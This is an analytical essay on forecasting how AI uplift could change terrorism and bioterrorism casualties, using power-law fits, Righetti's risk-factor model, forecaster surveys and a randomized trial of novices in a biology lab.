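Under a power law, the logarithm of x/x₀ has an average of 1/a. An analyst can therefore estimate a from n events by dividing n by the sum of their logarithms. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* gives the standard error of this estimate, its typical error from chance alone, as approximately

a / √n

With 100 events and a = 1.4, the standard error is 0.14. A fall to 1.2 is less than 1.5 standard errors, so a year of data from the invented example would leave real doubt about whether anything had changed.

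A common rule is to take a difference seriously when it reaches two standard errors. If the old exponent is known exactly, reaching that threshold requires about (2a / (a − b))² events.

| New exponent (from 1.4) | Factor at 1,000 deaths | Factor at a million deaths | Events needed | Years, at 100 events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.3 | 100 | 49 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 10 | 196 | 2 |
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 784 | 8 |
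| 1.35 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3,136 | 31 |

These numbers are low, because an analyst with exactly that many events has only about an even chance of detecting the change. A four-in-five chance requires nearly twice as many events in most rows. For a harm that produces five events a year, detecting the fall to 1.2 would take about 40 years. A doubling of frequency is much easier to detect, and in the invented example it would be detectable within a few months.

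The method also relies on the assumption that the exponent changed equally at every event size. Half of the events in the example kill 16 people or fewer, so the estimate of a depends mostly on small events. If AI helped only the most capable groups, small events would not change and the estimate would barely move. Waiting for large events would not reveal a change any sooner. Over ten years, the expected number of events with at least 1,000 deaths is 1.6 under the old exponent and four under the new one. Even under the old exponent, there is about an 8% chance of four or more.

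If one event in a hundred changes method, the change is even harder to find this way. It shifts the fitted exponent by about 0.014, which would take about 40,000 events to detect. An investigator who recorded the method used in each event would notice the change far sooner.

Changes in record-keeping and in the choice of starting size can also move the exponent. Clauset and colleagues found that the tail exponent for terrorism rose from about 1 to about 1.5 after 1998, when the database's managers began to include many more domestic attacks. They attribute the rise, which is more than twice the change in the invented example, to missing domestic attacks in the earlier years. When Clauset and Woodard refitted their curve to random resamples of the same attacks, 15% of the fits started at four or five deaths, and these had an average tail exponent of about 1.2, compared with 1.4 overall.

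Small samples may not show whether a power law is the right curve. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* recommends at least about 50 events for estimating the exponent. But it also shows three samples of 100 values, one from a power law and two from other distributions, that all look roughly straight on the log-log plots used to recognise power laws.

For the first years after a new AI capability appears, a forecaster has to assume a value for the exponent. The forecaster should probably publish forecasts for several values, since the data can't yet rule them out.

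### Attack and defence together

Defenders also use AI. Police might find plots faster and hospitals might save more of the wounded, so the factors k and s must reflect the net effect of AI use by attackers and defenders, and either factor can be below 1.

The casualty record already reflects the defences of its time. Clauset and Woodard point out that the data contain only events that occurred, so estimates from them are conditional on past efforts at prevention. A forecaster who subtracts the effect of ordinary policing from the base rate therefore counts it twice, and only changes in defence belong in the factor.

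Suppose there are 500 plots a year and the police stop 80% of them, which leaves the 100 events in the example. AI then raises the number of plots by half, to 750. What happens next depends on the police:

- If they still stop 80%, there are 150 events, and k is 1.5.
- If they can stop only the same 400 plots as before, there are 350 events, and k is 3.5.
- If AI helps them to stop 90%, there are 75 events, and k is 0.75.

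The same increase in attempts can therefore more than triple the harm or reduce it by a quarter. A casualty record doesn't help determine which case applies, because it leaves out most of the plots that police stopped.

Defence can change the other parameters too. If better emergency care cut deaths by a fifth in every event, s would be 0.8 and the rate of large events would fall by about 27%. In the planning model, if police became better at finding plots over time, d would rise and the tail would become lighter, so large attacks would fall by a greater proportion than small ones.

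Published estimates of uplift often leave out defence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* predicts more successful attacks on the assumption that defences do not improve. Even so, two of its nine scenarios had a lower estimated risk with the AI of late 2025 than without it. The paper suggests this is partly because AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and partly because the language models it used as simulated experts gave unrealistically narrow ranges. A factor below 1 can therefore result from the estimation method, and a forecaster should check for this before attributing the reduction to defenders.

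### Why a test of skills does not give k

Developers often test whether people complete a dangerous task more often with AI than without it, or how much of the task an AI system can complete by itself. These tests measure at most one part of k, so the resulting ratio is not a full estimate of k.

An attack usually takes several steps, all of which have to succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* writes the chance of success as a product,

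P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. If AI raises one step from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, P rises by a factor of 1.8. If defenders use AI to lower another step from 0.5 to 0.2, P falls to 0.72 of its original value. A test of the first step alone would show only the 1.8.

The people in a test also differ from the people who commit attacks. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, 90 by experienced attackers who complete a certain step 90% of the time and 10 by novices who complete it 20% of the time. In a test on novices, AI doubles their success rate to 40%. If experienced attackers gain nothing and all other steps stay the same, the number of attempts that get past this step rises from 83 to 85, so k is about 1.02. But if AI also increases the number of novice attempts from 10 to 100, the number that get past the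 step rises to 121 and k is about 1.46. The test result is the same in both cases because the organisers choose how many people take part, so the test can't measure the increase in attempts.

Tests of AI systems working alone have similar gaps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* bases its cyber estimates on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It calls the results the best public proxy available but warns that they aren't a direct estimate of success in real crimes. Every run starts from the same point of entry, so the test leaves out the work of getting into the network. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* had no test of social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so it inferred that ability from tests of technical hacking.

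Calculating k from test scores requires an estimate of how each factor in the real process would respond. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes one procedure, in which analysts first estimate the risk without AI, and experts then judge how the number of attackers, the attempts by each, the chance of success and the damage would change at a given score. Those judgements can be wrong by a large factor. If the harm is common, a bad estimate of k will soon be apparent from the yearly count of events, but if very few events have been recorded, the same error could go unnoticed for decades.

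## Terrorist attacks with conventional weapons

Forecasting AI harms from historical casualty records is best supported for bombings and shootings. Databases list thousands of deadly attacks, and the distribution of deaths per attack changed little over four decades, even as attackers adopted new weapons and tactics.

### How likely an attack on the scale of 11 September was

Clauset and Woodard asked whether the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 was a freak event or was fairly likely given the rest of the record. They used the RAND-MIPT database, which lists 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. It records attacks by city, so New York is a separate event with 2,749 deaths. The next deadliest event, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500 people.

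In 994 of the attacks, at least ten people died. A power law with a density exponent of 2.4 (a tail exponent of 1.4) fits the death tolls of these attacks well, and the gaps between the curve and the data are no larger than chance would produce. The log-normal, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, and the stretched exponential fit about equally well. Both eventually fall faster than any power law, but they can stay close to one across the sizes seen so far.

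To get a probability from each curve, along with a measure of its uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard used a method called the bootstrap:

1. Remove the New York attack, so that it can't influence the curve that will judge it.
2. Draw a new list of the same length at random from the remaining attacks, returning each attack to the pool after drawing it. Some attacks will appear several times and others not at all.
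3. Fit the curve to the larger attacks in the new list.
4. Calculate the chance that at least one attack from that curve kills 2,749 people or more.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The average is the estimate, and the middle 90% of the results give its range.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power law from ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting size re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
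| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

So the chance was between 11% and 35%, which is too high to call the attack a freak event. The ranges cover the uncertainty within each curve but not the possibility that the curve itself is wrong. The power-law estimate rises to 53%, with a range of 12–85%, when the curve is fitted to the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly and includes 38,255 deadly attacks from 1970 to 2007.

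### Why a new tool might leave the shape alone

During those forty years, suicide bombing spread, the Soviet bloc collapsed, and many terrorist groups disappeared. Clauset and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each two-year period and found no steady trend in the exponent, though it jumped in 1998, when the database's coverage changed. Clauset and Woodard also cite work finding that the pattern did not depend on a group's size, age or experience. If every new tool changed the exponent, we would expect to see more evidence of it by now.

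Suicide bombing is probably the closest precedent for a chatbot that makes attackers more effective. In Clauset and colleagues' data, suicide attacks with explosives killed or injured an average of 41 people, compared with 14 for other explosive attacks. Yet removing the suicide attacks changed the tail exponent for explosives only from 1.52 to 1.55, well within the margin of error. A tactic can evidently make attacks much deadlier on average without making the tail of the distribution heavier.

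The exponents for at least the common weapons support the same conclusion. They are based on the number of people killed or injured, and the original paper reports them as density exponents, which are one higher than the ones used here.

| Weapon | Attacks with casualties | Tail exponent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 4,869 | 1.52 | 0.07 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 1.37 | 0.05 |
| Knives | 254 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
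| Fire | 133 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Other, unconventional or unknown | 1,000 | 1.17 | 0.09 |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Attackers used explosives or firearms in 87% of these attacks, and the tail exponents for the two weapons differ by less than two standard errors. A chatbot that helped attackers use either weapon, or led them to switch between the two, would probably not change the tail of the casualty distribution much.

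That argument is weaker for unconventional weapons. The "other" category, which includes the attacks of 11 September, has a heavier tail than guns or bombs. Chemical and biological weapons have the heaviest tail, but 19 attacks are too few to show that the pattern is stable. Clauset and colleagues also note that the casualty figure for the largest of these attacks, the sarin attack in Tokyo, is too high. If AI moved attackers from guns to unconventional weapons, the tail for all attacks combined could become heavier even if the exponent for each weapon stayed the same.

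Some evidence also points against stability. Clauset and Wiegel acknowledge that the power law breaks down when researchers split the attacks by region or by tactic. For explosives, the size at which the power law begins rose from between two and 20 casualties in the first three decades to 49 in the last, and Clauset and colleagues suspect that better explosives technology was partly responsible. New technology may therefore have changed the middle of the distribution. Researchers might also have missed a modest change in the tail, because distinguishing an exponent of 1.3 from one of 1.4 takes nearly 800 events and the whole record has only 994 of the right size. An unchanged exponent is still the sensible starting assumption for a chatbot-assisted bombing, but a forecaster should also try a slightly lower one.

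### A fivefold rise in attacks

Clauset and Woodard also used the other two curves to forecast 2012 to 2021, with the same three possible numbers of attacks. The table gives the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths.

| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

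Each step down the table is a fivefold rise in frequency with nothing else changed. It's easy to reproduce the middle power-law figure by hand. Two thousand attacks a year make 20,000 in a decade, and about 8.3% of deadly attacks kill at least ten people. An attack with 2,749 deaths is 274.9 times that size, so the expected number of attacks at least as large is

20,000 × 0.083 × 274.9^(−1.4) ≈ 0.64

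The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.64), or about 47%. With five times as many attacks, the expected number is 3.2 and the chance is 96%. The published figures of 46% and 94% are slightly lower, probably because Clauset and Woodard averaged over many fitted curves.

A fivefold rise would be an extreme effect of AI. If AI increased the number of attacks by a fifth, the expected number would rise from 0.64 to 0.77, and the chance of at least one attack would rise from 47% to 54%.

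The choice of curve makes a bigger difference than that. At 2,000 attacks a year, the log-normal implies 0.21 expected attacks of this size and the power law 0.62, so switching from the log-normal to the power law has about the same effect as tripling the number of attacks. However, under every curve, a fifth more attacks means a fifth more very large ones in expectation, provided the extra attacks resemble the old ones. Forecasters who disagree about the curve can therefore still agree on the percentage increase from AI.

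### What happened after 2011

No single attack from 2012 to 2021 killed 2,749 or more people, but this is only weak evidence for the log-normal over the power law. At 2,000 attacks a year, the log-normal gave an 81% chance of no attack that deadly in those ten years and the power law gave 54%, a ratio of 1.5.

The number of recorded terrorist attacks depends on the database. Mohler used the Global Terrorism Database to predict 1,000 to 3,000 attacks with at least ten deaths over the decade, and concluded that the middle of the three scenarios was the most likely. The Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank in Sydney, uses TerrorismTracker, which holds more than 66,000 incidents since 2007, according to the institute's *Global Terrorism Index* page. That is about 3,500 a year, including attacks in which nobody died, so 2,000 deadly attacks a year seems much closer to the actual number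 than 10,000. This comparison is rough because the databases define terrorism differently.

Somewhat smaller attacks allow a better check. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law implies an average of 3.7 attacks with at least 1,000 deaths in the 14 years from 2012 to 2025. At least two happened. Islamic State murdered more than 1,000 captured recruits near Camp Speicher in Iraq in 2014, and Hamas's attack on Israel in 2023 killed over 1,100 people. If the power law is right, there would be two or fewer such attacks more than a quarter of the time, so the record is consistent with it, although this is not a very demanding test.

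For attacks with more than 100 deaths, the same calculation gives six or seven a year. The institute's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counts five in 2024 and one in 2025. The 2025 figure is low, but there were also fewer attacks of every size that year.

The result depends partly on what counts as one attack. Islamic State killed thousands of Yazidis in northern Iraq in August 2014, over many days and in many villages. If that campaign counts as a single event, an attack on the scale of 11 September arguably did happen. Schoenberg (2013) had raised this problem in a comment on the original study, noting that where one attack ends and the next begins, or whether a massacre counts as terrorism or war, is often subjective.

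### Objections from other statisticians

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* printed six comments with the study, including Schoenberg's. Several commenters argued that the power law overstates the risk of the very largest attacks.

Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, which includes the power law as a special case but can also have a lighter tail or a maximum size. Their estimate of the chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September over the period depended heavily on the death toll at which they started the curve. It was about 9% when they started at ten deaths, 1% at 50 and close to zero at 100. They doubted that the 853 attacks with more than ten deaths were all comparable to 11 September, and compared the problem to extreme rainfall in the southern United States. Ordinary thunderstorms cause most of the rain there but tropical storms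 cause the extremes, so data on thunderstorms may be a poor guide to the worst floods.

Mohler found a similar problem in bombings. A single power law gave a 37% chance that explosives would produce an attack of that size. When he let the curve bend at 80 deaths, the chance fell to about 4%. He also questioned whether the power law made physical sense for every weapon. In a record of this length, the power law gives a 5% chance that the deadliest attack kills more than 12,000 people, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that with knives or guns.

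The data can't settle whether the largest attacks are rarer than a power law predicts. Given 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, a power law with a tail exponent of 1.4 predicts roughly 102 with more than 50 deaths, 39 with more than 100, and four with at least 500. Leaving out New York, Reich and Porter counted 102 with more than 50 deaths and 33 with more than 100. Only New York and Sinjar reached roughly 500. The largest attacks were a little rarer than predicted, but shortfalls of this size often happen by chance.

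In another comment, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on simulated data with a known answer. Its 90% ranges should have contained that answer about 90% of the time, and they roughly did in four of six tests. In the other two, they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time, so some of the published ranges may be too narrow.

Gill (2013) doubted that terrorist attacks over forty years could be independent draws from one distribution, given that terrorism had declined sharply in western Europe and grown in India. White (2013) used American presidents to illustrate the danger of assuming that past rates will continue. Assassins killed three of the ten presidents between 1865 and 1901, and White calculated that a forecaster in 1902 would have expected about five more assassinations during the twentieth century, but only one occurred.

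In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard argued that the power law deserved some priority because it was the only one of these curves with a published explanation of how terrorism might produce it. They also warned that flexible curves can fit random noise, especially when a higher starting size leaves fewer attacks to fit. They conceded that statisticians had no clear way to compare curves fitted to samples of different sizes.

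The second point is stronger. Reich and Porter had only 33 attacks above 100 deaths, and their margin of error at that size includes curves with and without a maximum death toll. The first point carries less weight because nobody had properly tested the proposed explanations. Neither point settles Mohler's question about what a weapon can physically do. The dispute hardly matters for an attack with 50 or 100 deaths, since there are plenty of cases and all the curves are close together. For an attack with thousands of deaths, a forecaster should give the results for several curves, including one that bends.

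### What is known about attackers' use of AI

The most detailed evidence comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who conducted nearly 60 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, according to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, an article for Homeland Security Newswire, she writes that the group has used chatbots since 2023 to improve its weapons and tactics and to learn from failed attacks. Former members told her that AI was important in learning to use armed drones. She describes the gains as incremental and says these cases have not reached the mass-casualty scale that AI safety experts fear.

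Interviews can show that militants used AI and believed it helped, but not how many more people died as a result. According to tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje*, a Croatian news report on the study, Google responded that Gemini's answers were not specific enough to enable real misuse, and Meta responded that the findings mostly concerned older versions of its models. The report also says that experts do not expect AI to replace the experience, organisation and logistics that complex attacks require.

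An Associated Press report from late 2025, which tportal carried as *Militantne skupine oduševljene moćnom tehnologijom*, described militants using AI mainly for propaganda, fake images and translation. It quoted a former CIA officer who thought more advanced uses were still mostly an aspiration. Juelich's interviews suggest that this assessment underestimated at least one group.

French police arrested a man in May 2026 over an alleged plot to attack a museum or a Jewish site in Paris, and NDTV reports that investigators believe he used AI to help plan it. In Britain, prosecutors allege that a 22-year-old man asked a chatbot for help joining Islamic State in Somalia, according to Axadle's *Man on trial in UK over alleged bid to join Islamic State*. He denies the charge. If the allegation is true, the chatbot may have helped with recruitment, which could affect the number of attacks without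 making any single attack deadlier.

Chatbots can also expose people who use them to plan attacks, because the conversations leave a record on a company's servers. In September 2026, Hungarian police detained a 16-year-old boy who had allegedly discussed violent attacks with a chatbot. 444's *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek, hogy egy 16 éves győri fiú* (2026) reports that the American company that runs the chatbot had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Hungary.

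Cases like these are a biased sample, because they mostly involve people the police caught. They are also weak evidence of how many extra plots would succeed. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* reports that security services stopped 97% of plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, compared with 68% of plots by adults alone. Suppose there were 100 adult plots, of which 32 succeeded, and AI led to another 100 plots that all involved minors. At those rates, only three of the extra plots would succeed, so doubling the number of plots would raise the number of attacks by about 9%.

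### Whether the numbers have moved

Terrorism declined worldwide as chatbots spread. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* counts 2,944 attacks and 5,582 deaths in 2025. Attacks fell by 22% and deaths by 28% from 2024, and the death toll was the lowest since the data began in 2007. Deaths peaked at 10,882 in 2015, years before modern chatbots existed.

Terrorism still worsened in 19 countries. Deaths rose by 70% in Colombia and by nearly 28% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In Nigeria they rose by 46% to 750, and Boko Haram and its offshoot, Islamic State West Africa Province, caused 80% of those deaths. These two groups have the best-documented use of AI, so the rise is consistent with AI having made them deadlier. But they had been using it since 2023, and the course of the insurgency could also explain a rise in 2025. Deaths in Western countries nearly quadrupled to 57, but one or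 two attacks can cause such a jump when the numbers are this small. The shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia alone killed 15 people, about as many as all terrorist attacks in the West killed in 2024.

Even where AI clearly helped, the attackers might have managed without it. Colombian armed groups carried out 77 drone attacks in 2024 and 2025, and the index traces their methods to the war in Ukraine without mentioning chatbots. If Boko Haram could have learned about drones the same way, AI's uplift there is the time it saved and the mistakes it prevented, not every drone death.

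Researchers can't detect a small effect of AI from yearly attack totals. If AI had increased attacks worldwide by 10% in 2025, there would have been about 2,680 without it, and that difference is hard to see when the count can fall by 22% in a single year. A large effect would be easier to detect, because for AI to have doubled the number of attacks in 2025, other causes would have had to cut them by about 60% in one year. To measure an effect between these sizes, researchers would need to compare similar groups with and without AI, or investigators would need to record which attacks AI had helped with.

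## Biological attacks, where few cases exist

Terrorists have used bombs and guns thousands of times, but they have rarely used germs and have never started an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a review that found nine deaths from bioterrorism between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the 2001 anthrax letters.

As with nuclear war, the empty record is strong evidence only against high rates. Righetti estimates the risk of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15% a year without more capable AI and 1% a year with it. The chance of a 50-year record containing none would be 93% at the lower rate and about 60% at the higher one, so the record is compatible with both.

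Forecasters can still estimate the frequency of attacks from factors such as the number of people who could make a virus and the share who would want to. To estimate deaths, they usually use records of natural epidemics.

### Estimating the frequency from its parts

Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, models one kind of attack, in which a single person or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Governments, larger groups and germs that don't spread between people are outside the model. It multiplies six factors:

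Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with enough money to try.
- L is the share who could make a known virus in a proper laboratory if nobody interfered.
- O is the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory, including the police.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths.
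- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups of people. The last row of the table multiplies the four central estimates.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Graduates in science or technology | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
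| Could overcome the other obstacles (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attacks per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

(Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share who are caught or stopped, but the figures are the share who get through.)

Expected attacks from the three groups add up to 0.008 a year, or one about every 125 years. With E at 20%, the chance of an epidemic is 0.16% a year. Righetti's own figure, from simulations that also vary each factor, is 0.15%. Biologists with PhDs are less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about three-quarters of the attacks, because they are more able and, in Righetti's judgement, more likely to try.

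The quality of evidence for these factors varies widely. Statistics on degrees and wealth give a decent estimate of A. For L, Righetti relies mostly on experts, who disagree. For O, he compares several reference classes, whose success rates differ widely. Two of 32 known plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War (6%) injured or killed the target. Terrorists succeeded in 45% of recorded attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 18 of 23 high-value heists (78%) succeeded. Righetti then adjusts the estimate upwards, because people who can make a virus are probably unusually capable in other ways.

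R, the rate of attempts, is the hardest to estimate. Righetti counts about two people in 30 years who resembled the graduates in the model and might have chosen to cause an epidemic if they had been able to. That gives about 0.01 attempts per million people per year. Attempts on US presidents are about ten times as common, and he chose an estimate of 0.03, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3. Many plots never become public, so the true rate could be well above the recorded rate. Public sources list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

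Opinion on E is also divided. In a survey Righetti consulted, answers fell into two clusters because respondents disagreed about whether any pathogen an attacker could copy today would spread widely. He gives the survey little weight and relies more on private conversations with experts. Readers can't check those conversations, though there are good reasons not to publish them.

### How AI changes the estimate

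Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a randomised trial, and that a panel of security experts rates attack plans made with AI as satisfactory. Righetti estimates the risk such AI systems would pose without safeguards.

| | Chance of an epidemic per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, without the AI | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
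| Righetti, with the AI | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers, without the AI | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Reviewers, with the AI | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The brackets give 90% ranges. The sevenfold increase is less uncertain than the level with or without the AI, because much of the uncertainty concerns E and D, which are the same in both cases and cancel out when a forecaster compares them. The large overlap between the two ranges therefore doesn't mean the AI might have no effect.

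The increase depends on several judgements as well as the trial result. Multiplying the central estimates again with one change at a time shows how much each change contributes.

| Changes so far | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' success in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| It also doubles for PhDs and rises tenfold for everyone else | 0.68% |
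| Graduates and everyone else also become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

A trial on graduates would measure only the first of these changes, which roughly triples the risk. Righetti assumed the others. The assumptions are plausible, since people may be more willing to attempt something that has become easier, but three of the eleven reviewers thought raising R was too speculative. Righetti left O unchanged because he expected AI's help with planning to be offset by the lower average ability of the people it newly enabled to make a virus, compared with those who could do so before.

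The reviewers were six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own numbers, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their estimates independently. They also disagreed with one another, and for some factors two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

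### Why the central estimates don't multiply

Righetti gives 2.5 million as the central estimate for D. A 0.15% annual chance of 2.5 million deaths comes to 3,750 deaths a year, yet he reports 2,000. This is probably because the 2.5 million and the 2,000 are different kinds of average. He calls the 2.5 million a "range mean", whereas the 2,000 is the median of many simulated results.

In a skewed distribution, the mean and the median can be far apart. Righetti's 90% range for D is 100,000 to 10 million, and a log-normal distribution with that range has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. Multiplying the median by 0.15% gives 1,500, which is fairly close to 2,000. The AI scenario has a similar discrepancy, since 1.05% of 2.5 million is about 26,000 but the reported figure is 14,000.

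"Expected deaths" normally means the mean, which is about four times the median if the simulated results are roughly log-normal. The mean would then be around 8,000 deaths a year without the AI and nearly 60,000 with it. These means are the right figures for a cost-benefit calculation, and they come almost entirely from the unlikely cases in which several factors are high at once.

Righetti gave the reviewers a point of comparison, a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic the size of COVID-19, with 30 million deaths. That risk alone would cause an average of 300,000 deaths a year.

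### What a larger group of forecasters expected

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a similar risk. They estimated how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This includes accidents as well as attacks, which Righetti thinks may be one reason their estimates were higher than his.

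The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. Experts gave 1.25% for a world in which AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza. This fell to 0.4% if AI models had safeguards and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

The researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, though the median respondent had not expected AI to do so until after 2030. They also found that AI had probably reached another of the listed capabilities.

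Taken literally, the experts' answers then imply that the risk for 2028 is 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters nearly the same question after o3 had passed the test, the median answer was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the respondents were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. Still, it suggests that people overestimate how much a test result will alarm them. Alternatively, forecasters may no longer have believed by late 2025 that a written test was a good guide to laboratory work.

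These forecasts are hard to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends that panels on biological risk include weapons experts and people who work in biodefence, and that all members be trained in calibration, which means matching their stated confidence to how often they are right. Jackson and colleagues report that groups of human experts diverge on such questions, so even the human baseline is uncertain. Some participants in their workshop wanted to find out whether language models could substitute for experts, while others were concerned that nobody had validated the method. A trial in a real laboratory can test one of the factors that determine how likely an epidemic is, but it can't establish the overall likelihood.

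### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. One group could use the internet without AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represented the skills needed to make a virus.

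The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Very few people in either group succeeded, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, according to Hong and colleagues. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a lower chance of success with AI, though the estimated probability that AI helps at least somewhat is 86%. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

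Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong, and that watching someone work may teach manual skills better than text does.

Their estimate can replace the assumed jump from 1% to 11% in Righetti's model. If AI multiplies laboratory success by 1.4 for everyone except PhDs, the central estimates give a 0.18% yearly chance of an epidemic instead of 0.16%. With a factor of 2.62, the top of the range, the chance is 0.23%. The increase is small because PhDs account for most of the risk in the model without AI, and the trial didn't test them. The trial also didn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and it didn't measure whether AI makes people more willing to try.

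The trial used models from mid-2025, and AI companies have released much more capable ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. The trial is better evidence about the gap between written tests and laboratory work than about the risk today.

It also provided a rare check on the forecasters. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to predict them.

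| | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions even though they know the most about the work, but there were only 17 of them. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner. In the 2025 study, forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test, while here they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Correcting their forecasts of the overall risk in only one direction would therefore be a mistake.

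After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found that AI made success five times as likely, the median forecaster would raise the estimate to 0.7%. In these forecasts, as in Righetti's model, a large gain in laboratory success produces a smaller increase in risk.

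### Borrowing deaths from natural epidemics

Since there are no deliberate epidemics to count, Righetti uses deaths from natural ones. He relies mainly on a 2021 study by Marani and co-authors, which found that the severity of epidemics since 1600 follows a power law, also called a Pareto distribution.

The average depends heavily on the largest events. Most of the estimates Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. When he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

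A hypothetical power law shows why this happens. Suppose that epidemics kill at least 10,000 and at most 1 billion people, with a tail exponent of 0.6. Half of them kill fewer than about 32,000, but the average is 1.5 million. Only 0.3% kill more than 100 million, yet without those the average would be 0.6 million. Four centuries of data are too few to estimate the frequency of such rare events well, so the average depends heavily on the assumed maximum.

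The choice of curve matters too. If Righetti's range for D describes individual epidemics, the log-normal that fits it gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance that an epidemic kills more than 100 million people. The invented power law has a fairly similar average, but it puts that chance at about 1 in 340. It also includes many more small epidemics, with three-quarters killing fewer than 100,000 people, compared with 5% in the log-normal.

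Forecasters have to convert the data before using them. Marani and co-authors measure severity in deaths per year, so Righetti assumes that an epidemic lasts two years and doubles the figure. Recorded deaths can also be far too low. The data include 2.5 million recorded COVID-19 deaths from the first 72 weeks of the pandemic, whereas Righetti estimates 20 million excess deaths over three years.

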